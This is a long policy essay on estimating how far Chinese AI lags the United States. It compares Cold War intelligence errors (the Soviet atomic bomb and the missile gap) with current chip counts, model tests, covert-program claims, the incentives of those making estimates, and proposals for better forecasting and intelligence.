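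In practice, *d* is the hard number to estimate, because an agency knows which programs it has found but not how many it has missed. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, describes the same problem inside organizations, which tend to underestimate how many insiders are working against them because the best ones may never be caught. An agency that judged itself by its successes would likewise set *d* too high. Testing a method on known sites, as Clymer did, gives a measured value, but the owners of most known sites weren't hiding them.

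The chance of detection also depends on the program's size. Suppose the analyst splits the 10 percent probability of a covert program equally between a large program, which the search would find 70 percent of the time, and a small one, which it would find 20 percent of the time. After a year in which the search finds nothing, the probability of a large program falls to about 1.6 percent and that of a small one to about 4.2 percent. The analyst should now think a covert program is less likely, and that any program that does exist is probably small.

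### Kuiken's advice

In May 2025 Mike Kuiken, of the commission that advises Congress on China, told an audience in Washington that China was doing better than Americans thought. "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," he said, according to The Washington Times, adding, "We should assume that at all times."

If Kuiken meant that the best Chinese model on any given day is one its developer hasn't released, he was almost certainly right. But the same is true of American companies, and the advice includes no figure for how far either side's unreleased models are ahead of its released ones.

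If Kuiken meant that China probably has a large secret effort, his advice is much harder to defend. An analyst who assumes this "at all times" is in the last row of the table, where no search result can change the conclusion. Kuiken drew his lesson from DeepSeek's sudden gains, but DeepSeek worked largely in public, so its gains are poor evidence that China's best work is hidden.

A more modest case for the advice is that a government might reasonably prepare for a hidden program it thinks unlikely, as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. It would still need some idea of the program's size, because preparing for 10,000 hidden chips is very different from preparing for a million. Kuiken also had a policy to promote. His commission had recommended a government program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he put the cost at $10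 billion to $30 billion over several years. He told the same audience that America should be constantly racing and "pouring resources" into AI.

### Beijing Military City

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council writing in a personal capacity, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a military complex under construction in southwest Beijing could house a data center campus for AGI. He starts from a Financial Times report on the guarded site, which covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground building. The site has room to grow and a lake that could supply cooling water, and its official purpose would explain the heavy security. He adds that a single big campus is better for training than scattered sites, because chips that are far apart lose time exchanging data.

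He also reports finding no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there in what he calls a "preliminary, non-specialist review". ChatGPT generated the excavators in the picture with his post.

By Bayes' rule, a clue raises the probability of a program only if the clue is more likely with the program than without it. Webster himself thinks the complex is probably a hardened command center. Such a center would be large, heavily guarded and partly underground whether or not it held AI chips, so these features are little evidence that it does. They show only that the site could hold a data center, as many sites in China could.

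The single campus he argues for would also make the program easier to find. At about a kilowatt for each H100, a campus with 100,000 of them would need around 100 megawatts, and one with a million would need around a gigawatt. Either campus would need a source for that much power and a way to release the heat. The chips would also be missing from the rest of China's supply.

Webster notes that the Communist Party would try to conceal the evidence if it were committed to a covert program. His failure to find any is therefore weak evidence against such a program, but it is not evidence for one. The probability that a particular complex houses a covert program should also start much lower than the probability that the country has one somewhere. If an analyst began at 1 percent and thought that a review like Webster's would find a real program 20 percent of the time, finding nothing would lower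 the probability to 0.8 percent. A specialist's search of the site for power lines, substations and cooling equipment would be more useful than further argument about what the site could hold.

### What is publicly known about state direction and secrecy

Several researchers argue that the Chinese state directs the country's frontier AI work. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, describes China's effort as "a single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power". It points to the government's 2017 AI plan, which already mentioned the theory of general artificial intelligence. The plan is good evidence of what Beijing wanted but weaker evidence that Beijing controls what the leading companies do. DeepSeek, which began as a hedge fund's side project, fits Jamestown's description badly.

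Wuhan's state-led AI project is ambitious but not covert, since outsiders can write reports about it. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says state-backed organizations there are putting AI into industry and daily life in the hope that the experience will help it develop into AGI. They see the city as a stepping stone to the rest of China. The report also describes Wuhan's large computing centers.

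Researchers have learned about the Chinese military's use of AI mostly from its own published documents. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI procurement documents from the past three years. It reports that the military is buying American chips, along with models trained on American chips or distilled from American models. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation studied several hundred military tenders from six months of 2025 and saw a shift toward Chinese-made chips. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), found signs of military demand for Huawei chips but could not verify all of Cheung's tenders or confirm his conclusion. These sources show the military buying AI from outside suppliers and contain no sign of a secret frontier laboratory.

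Claims that states are hiding their frontier models have less support. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* described three ways China might handle a comparable model. The developer might release it, ministries and trusted companies might get it first, or, in the "black-box" case, it might stay inside laboratories and ministries while outsiders heard only rumors. The article presents these as its writers' own theories and does not report that any has happened. Even in the black-box case, foreign governments would know which laboratories to watch, because the state would be hiding a model rather than a whole program.

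The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. A government might give that advice to protect secrets, or because it feared that American officials would detain or question its citizens. Specialists with no identifiable employer would be a stronger sign of a covert program than travel advice to prominent people whose employers are well known.

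## Is AI estimation more likely to repeat the atomic bomb error or the missile gap error?

People can cite Cold War precedents for thinking that the United States either underrates or overrates Chinese AI. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb nearly four years before the date the CIA considered most probable. In the missile gap error, American agencies forecast between 50 and 250 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, but the Soviets had four.

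Both errors came from assumptions about Soviet industry. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, argues that Americans predicted the Soviet bomb too late because hubris led them to underrate Soviet factories. Ten years later, American analysts assumed the reverse. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes their missile forecasts as extrapolations from American economic capacity, and cites the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found that analysts often used "the American analogue" to settle ambiguous points. Comparing a rival with the United States can therefore lead analysts to assume either that the rival can't do what Americans did or that it will.

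### Uranium and chips

In the 1940s American analysts assumed that a shortage of uranium would delay the Soviet bomb until 1953. After 2022 many officials assumed that export controls on chips would keep Chinese AI well behind. Soviet engineers learned to use low-grade ore, and Chinese engineers similarly got more out of weaker chips. Both countries also drew on American work, the Soviets through spies and the Chinese laboratories through published research and, according to American agencies, distillation.

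The fear of underrating China rests on recent events as well as analogy. A Huawei phone surprised Washington in August 2023, and DeepSeek-R1 did so again in January 2025. Estimates based on chips still put China further behind than tests of its models do.

The comparison with uranium fails in one important way. The Soviets had to collect enough plutonium for a first bomb only once, and the amount was fixed. The compute needed to match the best AI models keeps rising, because the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If a Chinese laboratory had as much compute as the leader uses for its largest run and then got no more, it would have a fifth of what the leader uses after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. Better methods would help the laboratory, but they would also help the leader. A shortage of chips can therefore delay every new Chinese model.

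Two public episodes have also shown officials that they should not assume export controls cap Chinese progress. The muted reaction to DeepSeek's V4 suggests that some of them learned this, but the assumption could easily return. If an official concluded from the restrictions of November 2026 and the reported delay to Zhipu's next model that Chinese progress had stalled, they would be inferring a date from a controlled input, as the CIA did in 1949.

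### The missile gap and the "race"

The journalist Garrison Lovely made the comparison with the missile gap in November 2024, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had just recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found a handful of references to AGI, all in the sections recommending that the US race to build it. The commissioners also confused ChatGPT with the models behind it, and defined AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the best humans at everything.

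The American missile estimate of 1957 has a similar flaw, because its conclusions omit the drafters' admission that they had no evidence of a Soviet plan for 500 missiles. In 2024 Reuters included Helberg's remark unchallenged in a 300-word story, which far more people would read than the report.

Lovely also looked at China's 2017 plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and a target for the size of the industry that he converts to about $190 billion in today's money. That is less than a quarter of the $827 billion global AI market projected for that year in a forecast he cites. He reads this as ordinary industrial ambition.

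*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, adds more recent evidence. China's main blueprint for its AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is noncommittal. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists don't expect larger language models to lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute in Beijing, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao argue that a general intelligence would need a body. On this account, Americans are mirror-imaging. Many in Washington believe that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, and they assume that Beijing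 believes it too.

Part of the dispute comes from the word "race". Chinese companies compete with American ones, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. But Helberg's claim was about China, which most readers would take to mean the Chinese state. Lovely showed that the commission had not supported this claim but, as he acknowledges, he did not show that it was false. Public plans are also a poor guide to anything a government wants to keep secret. Transformer's strongest point is that Beijing had made no concerted move to centralize compute, but the draft plan for a $295 billion national network of data centers would be a step toward doing so, if the government adopts it and can get the chips.

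Lovely later added a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who summarizes what the physicist Steve Hsu learned from investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024. Hsu reported that they had no interest in an AI arms race, and that nobody would spend a billion dollars on one training run without clear support from the top. They were content to let the Americans take the risks and to catch up a few years later, making their money by deploying the technology cheaply.

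Hsu had been talking up Chinese technology for years, so his report that China was not racing deserves more weight than the same report from a skeptic. But its timing soon looked wrong. About two months later, DeepSeek released R1, after final training runs that cost millions of dollars rather than a billion. Someone who relied on Hsu's account would have avoided the missile gap error about Chinese intentions but made the atomic bomb error about Chinese capability.

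The missile gap is also a poor guide to China's capability. Khrushchev boasted of missiles when he had almost none, whereas foreign testers have run Chinese models on their own machines and found them months behind the best American ones. Critics of the race story are much more convincing about what Beijing wants than about how good Chinese laboratories are.

### How far the comparisons hold

| | Soviet bomb, to 1949 | Soviet ICBMs, 1957–61 | Chinese AI, 2025–26 |
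|---|---|---|---|
| Main input in the estimates | Uranium ore | Factory capacity | Chips and spending |
| What analysts knew well | The calcium shipments from Bitterfeld | How the tested missile performed | How released models perform |
| What they knew badly | Ore supply, the date the first reactor started | Production and deployment | Unreleased models, chip stocks |
| What the rival made public | Nothing | Tests and boasts | Models, papers, prices |
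| What settled the argument | Radioactive dust | Satellite photographs | Nothing so far |
| Size of the error | Nearly four years | 50–250 launchers forecast, four built | Months, where anyone can check |

In all three cases analysts had solid knowledge of the part they could test and were tempted to draw conclusions from it about the rest. The Americans inferred from the SS-6 missile's successful tests that the Soviets would deploy it widely. Similarly, a Chinese model's good score on hacking tasks doesn't show that the Chinese armed forces use the model or have a better one.

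Officials also still want a single number. Defense planners wanted a count of Soviet missiles from Sherman Kent, who would have preferred not to give one, and officials now ask how many months China is behind.

Chinese AI companies need customers, so a wrong estimate of what they can do lasts only until somebody tests their next model. In the 1940s the Soviet bomb program had no customers and published nothing that could correct the CIA's estimate of when it would succeed. Public testing also limits deception. The engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), warns that a rival can fake progress in AI fairly easily and frighten others into copying abilities that may not be achievable. That is a real danger with staged demonstrations and military systems, but it hardly applies to a model that anyone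 can download.

AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which either happens or doesn't. R1 crossed no threshold that anyone had defined beforehand, though many people treated it like a nuclear test. An analyst who says China is a year behind can defend the claim almost indefinitely by switching benchmarks.

AI progress has no natural unit, which makes this worse. Once satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union, most American agencies could agree on how many launchers it had. In AI, a gap of 3 percent on one benchmark and a lag of six months on another can both be correct, so people could keep arguing about an "AI gap" even with all the evidence.

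An error of a few months in estimating the American lead in AI is much shorter than the four-year error of 1949, but it is not small compared with the lead. In 1949 the CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb implied that the American nuclear monopoly would last about eight years, and it lasted four. The Institute for Progress calculates from compute that the American lead in AI is 13 months, and tests give half that. In both cases, the estimate from inputs was roughly twice the lead that outputs showed.

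### What other nuclear estimates show

Two famous errors can't show which way intelligence agencies usually go wrong. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined a larger set of cases for "Misestimation", their 2014 article on American failures to predict nuclear weapons programs. *Misunderestimation*, a 2006 conference paper from the same research, covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It concludes that the United States overestimated their programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, the count by 2010 was nine overestimates in 16 cases, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. The nine included Libya, North Korea and Iran.

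*Misunderestimation* puts most of the blame on policy, with smaller contributions from culture and organization. Montgomery's example in 2010 was North Korea. American warnings about its uranium program became more ominous in the early 2000s as relations got worse, and he thought the evidence for the program dubious. A few months later, in November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. A count like this therefore depends heavily on when the researcher makes it, because an apparent overestimate can become a fair warning when a hidden site is revealed. The plant doesn't prove, however, that the earlier warnings were right about the pace of the work.

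Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, got nearly the opposite result. He compared American, British and German estimates of nuclear programs during the Cold War and wrote in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. If that ratio held for all the American and British estimates, fewer than one in a hundred was too high.

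The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Montgomery's team scored countries and Bollfrass scored individual estimates. Analysts can write many accurate reports on a country over 20 years and still exaggerate its program at a critical moment. The choice of countries may also matter, since analysts have many chances to overestimate a state that tried and failed to build a bomb, such as Libya.

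*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) covers close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of other countries' nuclear intentions. Close to 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct. Accuracy improved from very poor in the late 1950s to very good in the 1960s, which the study attributes to learning from early failures.

In *Nuclear Futures*, Yusuf surveyed decades of forecasts of how many countries would get the bomb and found them far too high, with independent experts further off than intelligence agencies. He writes that early Cold War forecasters put too much weight on technology. States with the means to build a bomb often chose not to, just as the Soviets chose not to deploy the SS-6 in large numbers.

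The direction of an error can also change within one case. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (2021), a study of estimates of India and Argentina, finds that clear overestimates were a minority and that agencies did not habitually inflate the danger unless they expected an arms race. In 1965, the year after China's first nuclear test, British intelligence overstated how quickly India could build a weapon. In the early 1970s, attention to China contributed to the opposite error. British and American analysts thought that India would build a bomb only if China or Pakistan forced it to, so they missed its preparations for the test of May 1974. They had also assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, although India had said openly that a "peaceful" explosion would break no agreement. After the test, analysts described India as keener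 on nuclear weapons than it was, and Bollfrass thinks they were partly making up for having missed the test. India did not decide on an arsenal until 1989.

American estimates had also reversed direction after earlier failures. A month after the first Soviet atomic test, Air Force intelligence credited the Soviets with the ability to bomb American cities. After the missile gap, forecasts of Soviet missiles were too low for a decade. Three examples don't establish a rule, and nobody has counted the cases in which a failure left the next estimate unaffected or improved it. Still, the reaction to DeepSeek fits them. Within four months of R1's release, Mike Kuiken was advising Americans always to assume that China's best work was hidden.

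Bollfrass's other findings suggest that Chinese AI will be hard to estimate, whether the errors are overestimates or underestimates. Agencies did worse on large, complex programs and on those that imported a lot, and China's AI industry is both large and dependent on foreign chips. Agencies usually described a country's current capabilities accurately, but its intentions were much harder to judge, and collecting more information about them did not reliably help.

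### Which error fits which question

Errors about the released Chinese models should be small in either direction, because anyone can test them. Analysts are more likely to repeat the atomic bomb error than the missile gap error when they use a chip count to predict when China will match a particular American model. That method has made China look further behind than it was, and new restrictions encourage people to use it again.

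The missile gap error is more likely in judgments about Beijing's intentions, such as whether the state is secretly sprinting toward AGI. Outsiders can't test such a claim, many of them expect an arms race, and intelligence on nuclear programs has been least accurate about intentions. The evidence for a sprint is also thin. Public documents suggest the government wants AI used throughout the economy, and no source has shown that a secret frontier laboratory exists.

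Officials may also tend to agree with whatever claim they are asked about. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials, finds that they are overconfident and too often accept false claims. If they are asked whether China has a secret AGI program, they will say yes too readily. They may agree just as readily if asked whether China is at least a year behind.

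### Who gains from a high or a low estimate

Technology companies have cited Chinese progress for years when lobbying the US government. According to Transformer, which cites the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data.

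Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. He may have meant only government spending, since American companies far outspend Chinese ones on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Investors can also profit from fear of falling behind China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 that called for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, then started a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers. The fund is worth more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

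An interested party can still be right. Wang's full-page advertisement in The Washington Post, which warned that America must win "the AI War", ran the day after both the inauguration and DeepSeek's release of R1, almost a week before investors noticed the model.

Some companies use Chinese progress to argue against regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran similar advertisements in 2025.

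Laboratories also have reasons to make China look weaker. A company that wants investors or government contracts benefits from telling officials that it is ahead of its competitors, as OpenAI did in 2024. Anthropic campaigns for tighter export controls, and its case is strongest if China is close now but would fall behind without American chips.

Nvidia's interests are mixed in another way. It calls export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. A high estimate of what Huawei can make supports that argument, since controls would then only give the market to a competitor. A high estimate of how many Nvidia chips smugglers have brought into China weakens it by giving a reason for stricter enforcement.

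Whether politicians prefer a high or a low estimate depends largely on who was in charge. Kennedy used the missile gap against the party in office. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said the model showed President Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Agencies are also tempted to favor estimates that suit them, as the Air Force was with Soviet missiles and CAISI may be with export controls.

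Beijing could gain from being overestimated or underestimated. Looking strong attracts customers and discourages rivals, and Huawei claims to have overtaken Nvidia in China. Looking weak might spare Chinese companies from further controls. Khrushchev's boasts helped bring on an American buildup that he could not match, so a careful government might avoid boasting. Nobody has published good evidence that Beijing coordinates what its companies claim. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, says Chinese propaganda aims to stop Americans from building data centers, but Transformer quotes no evidence from him.

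Critics of the race story have funders too. Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, is the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two research institutes whose work informed the Biden administration's policy of containing Chinese AI. The same foundation has therefore funded both sides, and knowing who paid for an estimate doesn't tell you whether it is too high or too low.

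### The cost of each error

During the Cold War, American intelligence professionals sometimes leaned toward the worst plausible case. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more defense spending than necessary.

The reasoning is sound if it is used to choose a plan. Suppose an analyst thinks that China's real lag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months, and that each month of overestimating the lag does three times as much harm as each month of underestimating it. The plan with the least expected harm assumes a lag of three months, which has a one-in-four chance of being too long. In general, if overestimating does *k* times as much harm per month, the planner should choose the lag that has a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of being too long. If both errors are equally harmful, that lag is six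 months, the middle of the range.

If the analyst builds this caution into the estimate itself, it can be applied twice. Suppose she reports a range of zero to six months, centered on three, because she wants to be safe. A planner who doesn't know this and applies the same rule will prepare for a lag of a month and a half, and nobody can tell from that figure how much of it reflects evidence and how much reflects caution.

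*Watching the Bear* identifies another weakness in the worst-case approach. Analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed and almost never recognized that the Soviets might be reacting to US actions. When a rival does react, an overestimate can help create the threat it describes. After 1961 the Soviet Union built missiles at great cost to match an American force that had grown partly because of the supposed missile gap.

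The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes a similar case about the first American atomic bomb. Fear of a Nazi bomb drove the scientists who promoted the Manhattan Project, but Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942. Without the American project, the Soviets would have had no secrets to steal and would have taken longer to build their own bomb. The article concedes that the scientists were right to start, given what they knew in 1942. But Gwern argues that once it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious project, the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked what they would do with the bomb, since other countries were sure to want one.

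Gwern asks the same question about AGI. If the United States reached it a year or two before China, other countries would know that it was possible and start racing, and he doubts that anyone has a plan for that year or two. An estimate of the lead is useful only if somebody would act differently with, say, a six-month lead than with a 12-month one.

Bollfrass weighs the two errors more evenly than the Cold War analysts did. An overestimate can cause a needless confrontation, as in his example of Iraq, while an underestimate can leave a government without time to prepare for a finished capability. Even a correct estimate may change nothing. According to an article on the CIA's website, policymakers concluded that they had no strong means of stopping the nuclear programs of North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan once those programs were well under way.

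Governments have more options with AI, and these show the harm each error could do. If American officials think Chinese models are a year behind on cyberattacks when the gap is four months, software companies and hospitals will have eight fewer months than they expected to fix their systems. If officials think China is about to pull ahead when it isn't, they may let American companies skip safety tests to save time. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the American AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

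## What would make estimates of rivals' AI more reliable?

Consistently leaning high or low when estimating a rival's AI progress reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both overestimates and underestimates, a government has to reason more carefully from the evidence it has or collect better evidence, some of which only the rival can supply.

### Assumptions that can fail visibly

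The CIA's date for the Soviet bomb was sound only if the Soviets could not use low-grade ore. If the analysts had written that condition next to the date, readers could have seen the condition become less plausible during 1948 and 1949. The missile forecasts similarly depended on the Soviets deploying in large numbers any missile that kept passing its tests.

Writing down an assumption helps more if analysts also name in advance an observation that would overturn it. In June 1947 the analysts wrote that their ore figure might be too low, but they didn't pursue the doubt. An analyst who thinks a chip shortage keeps China a year behind could predict that, for the next six months, no new Chinese model will match an American model less than nine months old on CAISI's private tests. If one does, the analyst has to give up the explanation or look for chips that the count missed.

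Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that the most deeply embedded assumptions don't feel like assumptions. They suggest asking scientists and engineers to take the rival's place and work under its constraints, both in the laboratory and on paper. If American engineers had tried to build the best model they could with 2,048 H800 chips, they might have shown officials well before January 2025 how capable a model could still be built under the export controls. The exercise would have helped less with the missile forecasts, because the Soviets could build the missiles and forecasters needed to know whether they wanted to. Langan Riekhof and Lin add that these exercises fail when participants don't know how the rival thinks and act as they themselves would.

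### When estimates agree and when they conflict

Agreement between estimates is weak confirmation when their errors come mostly from a shared source. Suppose two estimates of China's lag are each typically four months off. If their errors are unrelated, their average will typically be about 2.8 months off. If most of the error is shared (a correlation of 0.8), the average will typically be about 3.8 months off, hardly better than either alone. The published counts of smuggled chips have this weakness, as did the British and American forecasts of the Soviet bomb.

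Chip counts and model tests have little in common, so they are worth combining, and a conflict between them is informative. In 1947, the conflict between calcium shipments and ore surveys was a sign that the surveys had missed usable ore. The conflict between chip counts and model tests is likewise a sign that the estimate of inputs has missed something, perhaps rented chips or distillation.

### Dissent and probabilities

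The agencies already recorded dissent, and this was not enough to prevent the missile gap. In August 1960 the Army's dissent was worth heeding and the Air Force's was not, but a reader at the time had little way to tell. Langan Riekhof and Lin want a permanent devil's advocate among policymakers, like the contrarian units that American and Israeli intelligence have had for decades. Such a person could have asked in 1960 what it would mean if the missing launch sites did not exist. But colleagues may learn to discount someone whose job is to disagree.

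Attaching a probability to each claim makes it possible to find out later whose judgment was good. In 1948 the CIA's director told Truman that a Soviet nuclear test by mid-1950 was "remotely possible", which could have meant a wide range of odds. American analysts now work under a directive that sets numerical ranges for such words, and a "remote" chance means 1 to 5 percent. If those ranges had applied in 1948, Truman would have known how unlikely the analysts thought a test was, and after the Soviet test in 1949 readers could have seen how badly the analysts had judged the odds.

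Forecasts are usually scored by the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst gives a 10 percent chance that a Chinese laboratory will match a particular American model within six months, and another gives 40 percent. If it happens, the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.36. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.16. A single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better, but if both analysts give these same probabilities on many such questions, the second does better when more than a quarter of the events happen.

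There is some evidence that training makes forecasts more accurate. In a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence agencies' research arm began in 2011, about an hour of training in probability made people's forecasts roughly 10 percent more accurate for the rest of the year. A study that found national security officials overconfident also found that two minutes of training improved their judgments. Agencies can also score their own forecasts. The Canadian researchers David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from their country's intelligence reports and found them well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious, though this doesn't show that scoring improved the forecasts.

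Other popular techniques have done worse. Heuer's best-known method has analysts list competing explanations in a table and check each piece of evidence against all of them. A 2019 experiment with 50 intelligence analysts found only mixed evidence that this reduced bias, and the method may have added errors. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend about a dozen practices but test none of them, and they call their framework a starting point.

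The tournament also used questions that had clear answers within months. "How far behind is China?" has no such answer until somebody chooses the test, the date and the passing score. CAISI already commits to its benchmarks before it sees the results, and forecasters could use the same ones.

### What American agencies have and what they lack

The American intelligence agencies say little in public about how good Chinese AI is. In their March 2026 annual threat assessment, they called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). They wrote that China was using its large talent pool, data and government money to drive adoption at scale. The passages Defense One quotes include no estimate of how far China lags, no dates and no probabilities, so nobody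 could later check how accurate they were. Classified estimates may well be more specific.

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called on the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and CAISI to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It also called for regular comparisons of AI adoption by American and rival security services. Outsiders can see only a small part of the results, mainly CAISI's tests of Chinese models. Those tests largely fill the gap that Fist complained about after R1. A CAISI test of the R1 preview in November 2024 would have caught the DeepSeek error if somebody had passed the result to senior officials.

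Former officials and researchers have proposed further changes. The middle column of the table gives the position as they described it when they wrote.

| Task | What existed | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing foreign technology | A small office under the Director of National Intelligence | A Techno-Economic Intelligence Center with authority to analyze all sources and plan collection (The Cipher Brief) |
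| Looking ahead | The annual threat assessment | A yearly assessment of emerging technologies, briefed to Congress and the public (The Cipher Brief) |
| Talking to American companies | Permitted after a review that treats it as foreign intelligence collection | Looser rules and regular, mostly unclassified exchanges (The Cipher Brief) |
| Learning from surprises | Reviews of intelligence failures, as after September 11 and Iraq | Reviews of why policymakers ignored warnings (Langan Riekhof and Lin) |

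Looser rules on contact with companies would probably have helped most with DeepSeek, because Americans outside government were already following it. A yearly assessment would have been too slow, since the R1 preview appeared only two months before R1's release. A new center is less certain to help, because the CIA's central estimating office got the date of the Soviet bomb wrong.

Reviewing how policymakers responded to warnings would address their failure to act, which better analysis can't fix. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that blaming every surprise on a failure of warning lets officials avoid responsibility for warnings they ignored.

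Congress has paid more attention to other AI problems than to estimating rivals' progress. In July 2025, after a briefing on the AI race, House Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford said he hoped that year's intelligence bill would give the agencies more computing power, quicker purchasing of AI models and a trained workforce. All three concern the agencies' own use of AI. He also called out-computing China the "fundamental pillar" of success, though R1 had shown six months earlier how much a company could do with fewer chips.

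On 21 July 2026 the same committee heard former officials on threats to the United States. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that they mostly urged the agencies to protect American laboratories from spies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people inside American firms. Theft also affects estimates, because a rival that has stolen a method will reach the result sooner. The CIA's estimates of the Soviet bomb made too little allowance for theft. Analysts could correct the same mistake about China if counterintelligence officers told them what had been stolen from American laboratories.

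### Reading what China publishes

*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), from Georgetown's CSET, describes a pilot system for following Chinese work on general AI through open sources. The researchers began with a database of Chinese scientists, institutions and the links between them, and compiled indicators of progress and a bilingual list of 100 to 200 keywords. Software searched for the keywords in the database, in a large collection of scholarly papers, in the news and on the wider internet, and sent any matches to human analysts. The aim at that stage was to find out who was taking which steps toward general AI, not to measure how far anyone had got.

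In 2017 an American researcher dropped Xiamen University from his survey of AGI programs because its project had ended. In 2021, CSET's searches found a revived AI institute there, with professors who wrote about AGI and 93 papers coauthored with people at Tencent. Hannas and colleagues concluded that the university was moving back toward AGI research, although they did not find a major program.

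The researchers had followed Chinese AI for years but underestimated Wuhan. They were surprised to find that one school at Wuhan University had published the second-largest number of AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020. They had earlier noticed an unusually large research grant to a scientist in the city but treated it as an outlier, and they missed the opening of a big AI computing center there in May 2021.

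In both cases the system found activity, which is a poor measure of capability. The leading Chinese models that CAISI and UK AISI tested in 2026 came from companies in Hangzhou and Beijing, not Xiamen or Wuhan. An analyst who took papers about AGI as evidence of an approaching breakthrough would be making the missile gap error. But the system might well have picked out DeepSeek, whose staff published under their own names, as a laboratory to look at more closely. Hannas and colleagues wrote that the system would be fully operational only with a permanent owner, steady funding and help from outside experts.

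China has done this kind of work for much longer. Its Institute of Scientific and Technical Information, founded in 1956, collects and summarizes foreign research for Chinese users. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues said the United States had no comparable warning system for foreign science.

UK AISI is the closest counterpart to CAISI among America's allies, and it has tested Chinese models both alone and with CAISI. A British result is a useful check on an American one only when the two institutes choose their tests separately, so their joint assessment of Kimi K3 counts as a single piece of evidence.

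### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Rivals can also share information directly. American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI risks in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

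The Trump administration initially showed little interest in continuing. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking ability alarmed both governments. The Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held their first AI dialogue under this administration that September, during trade talks in the United States. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026).

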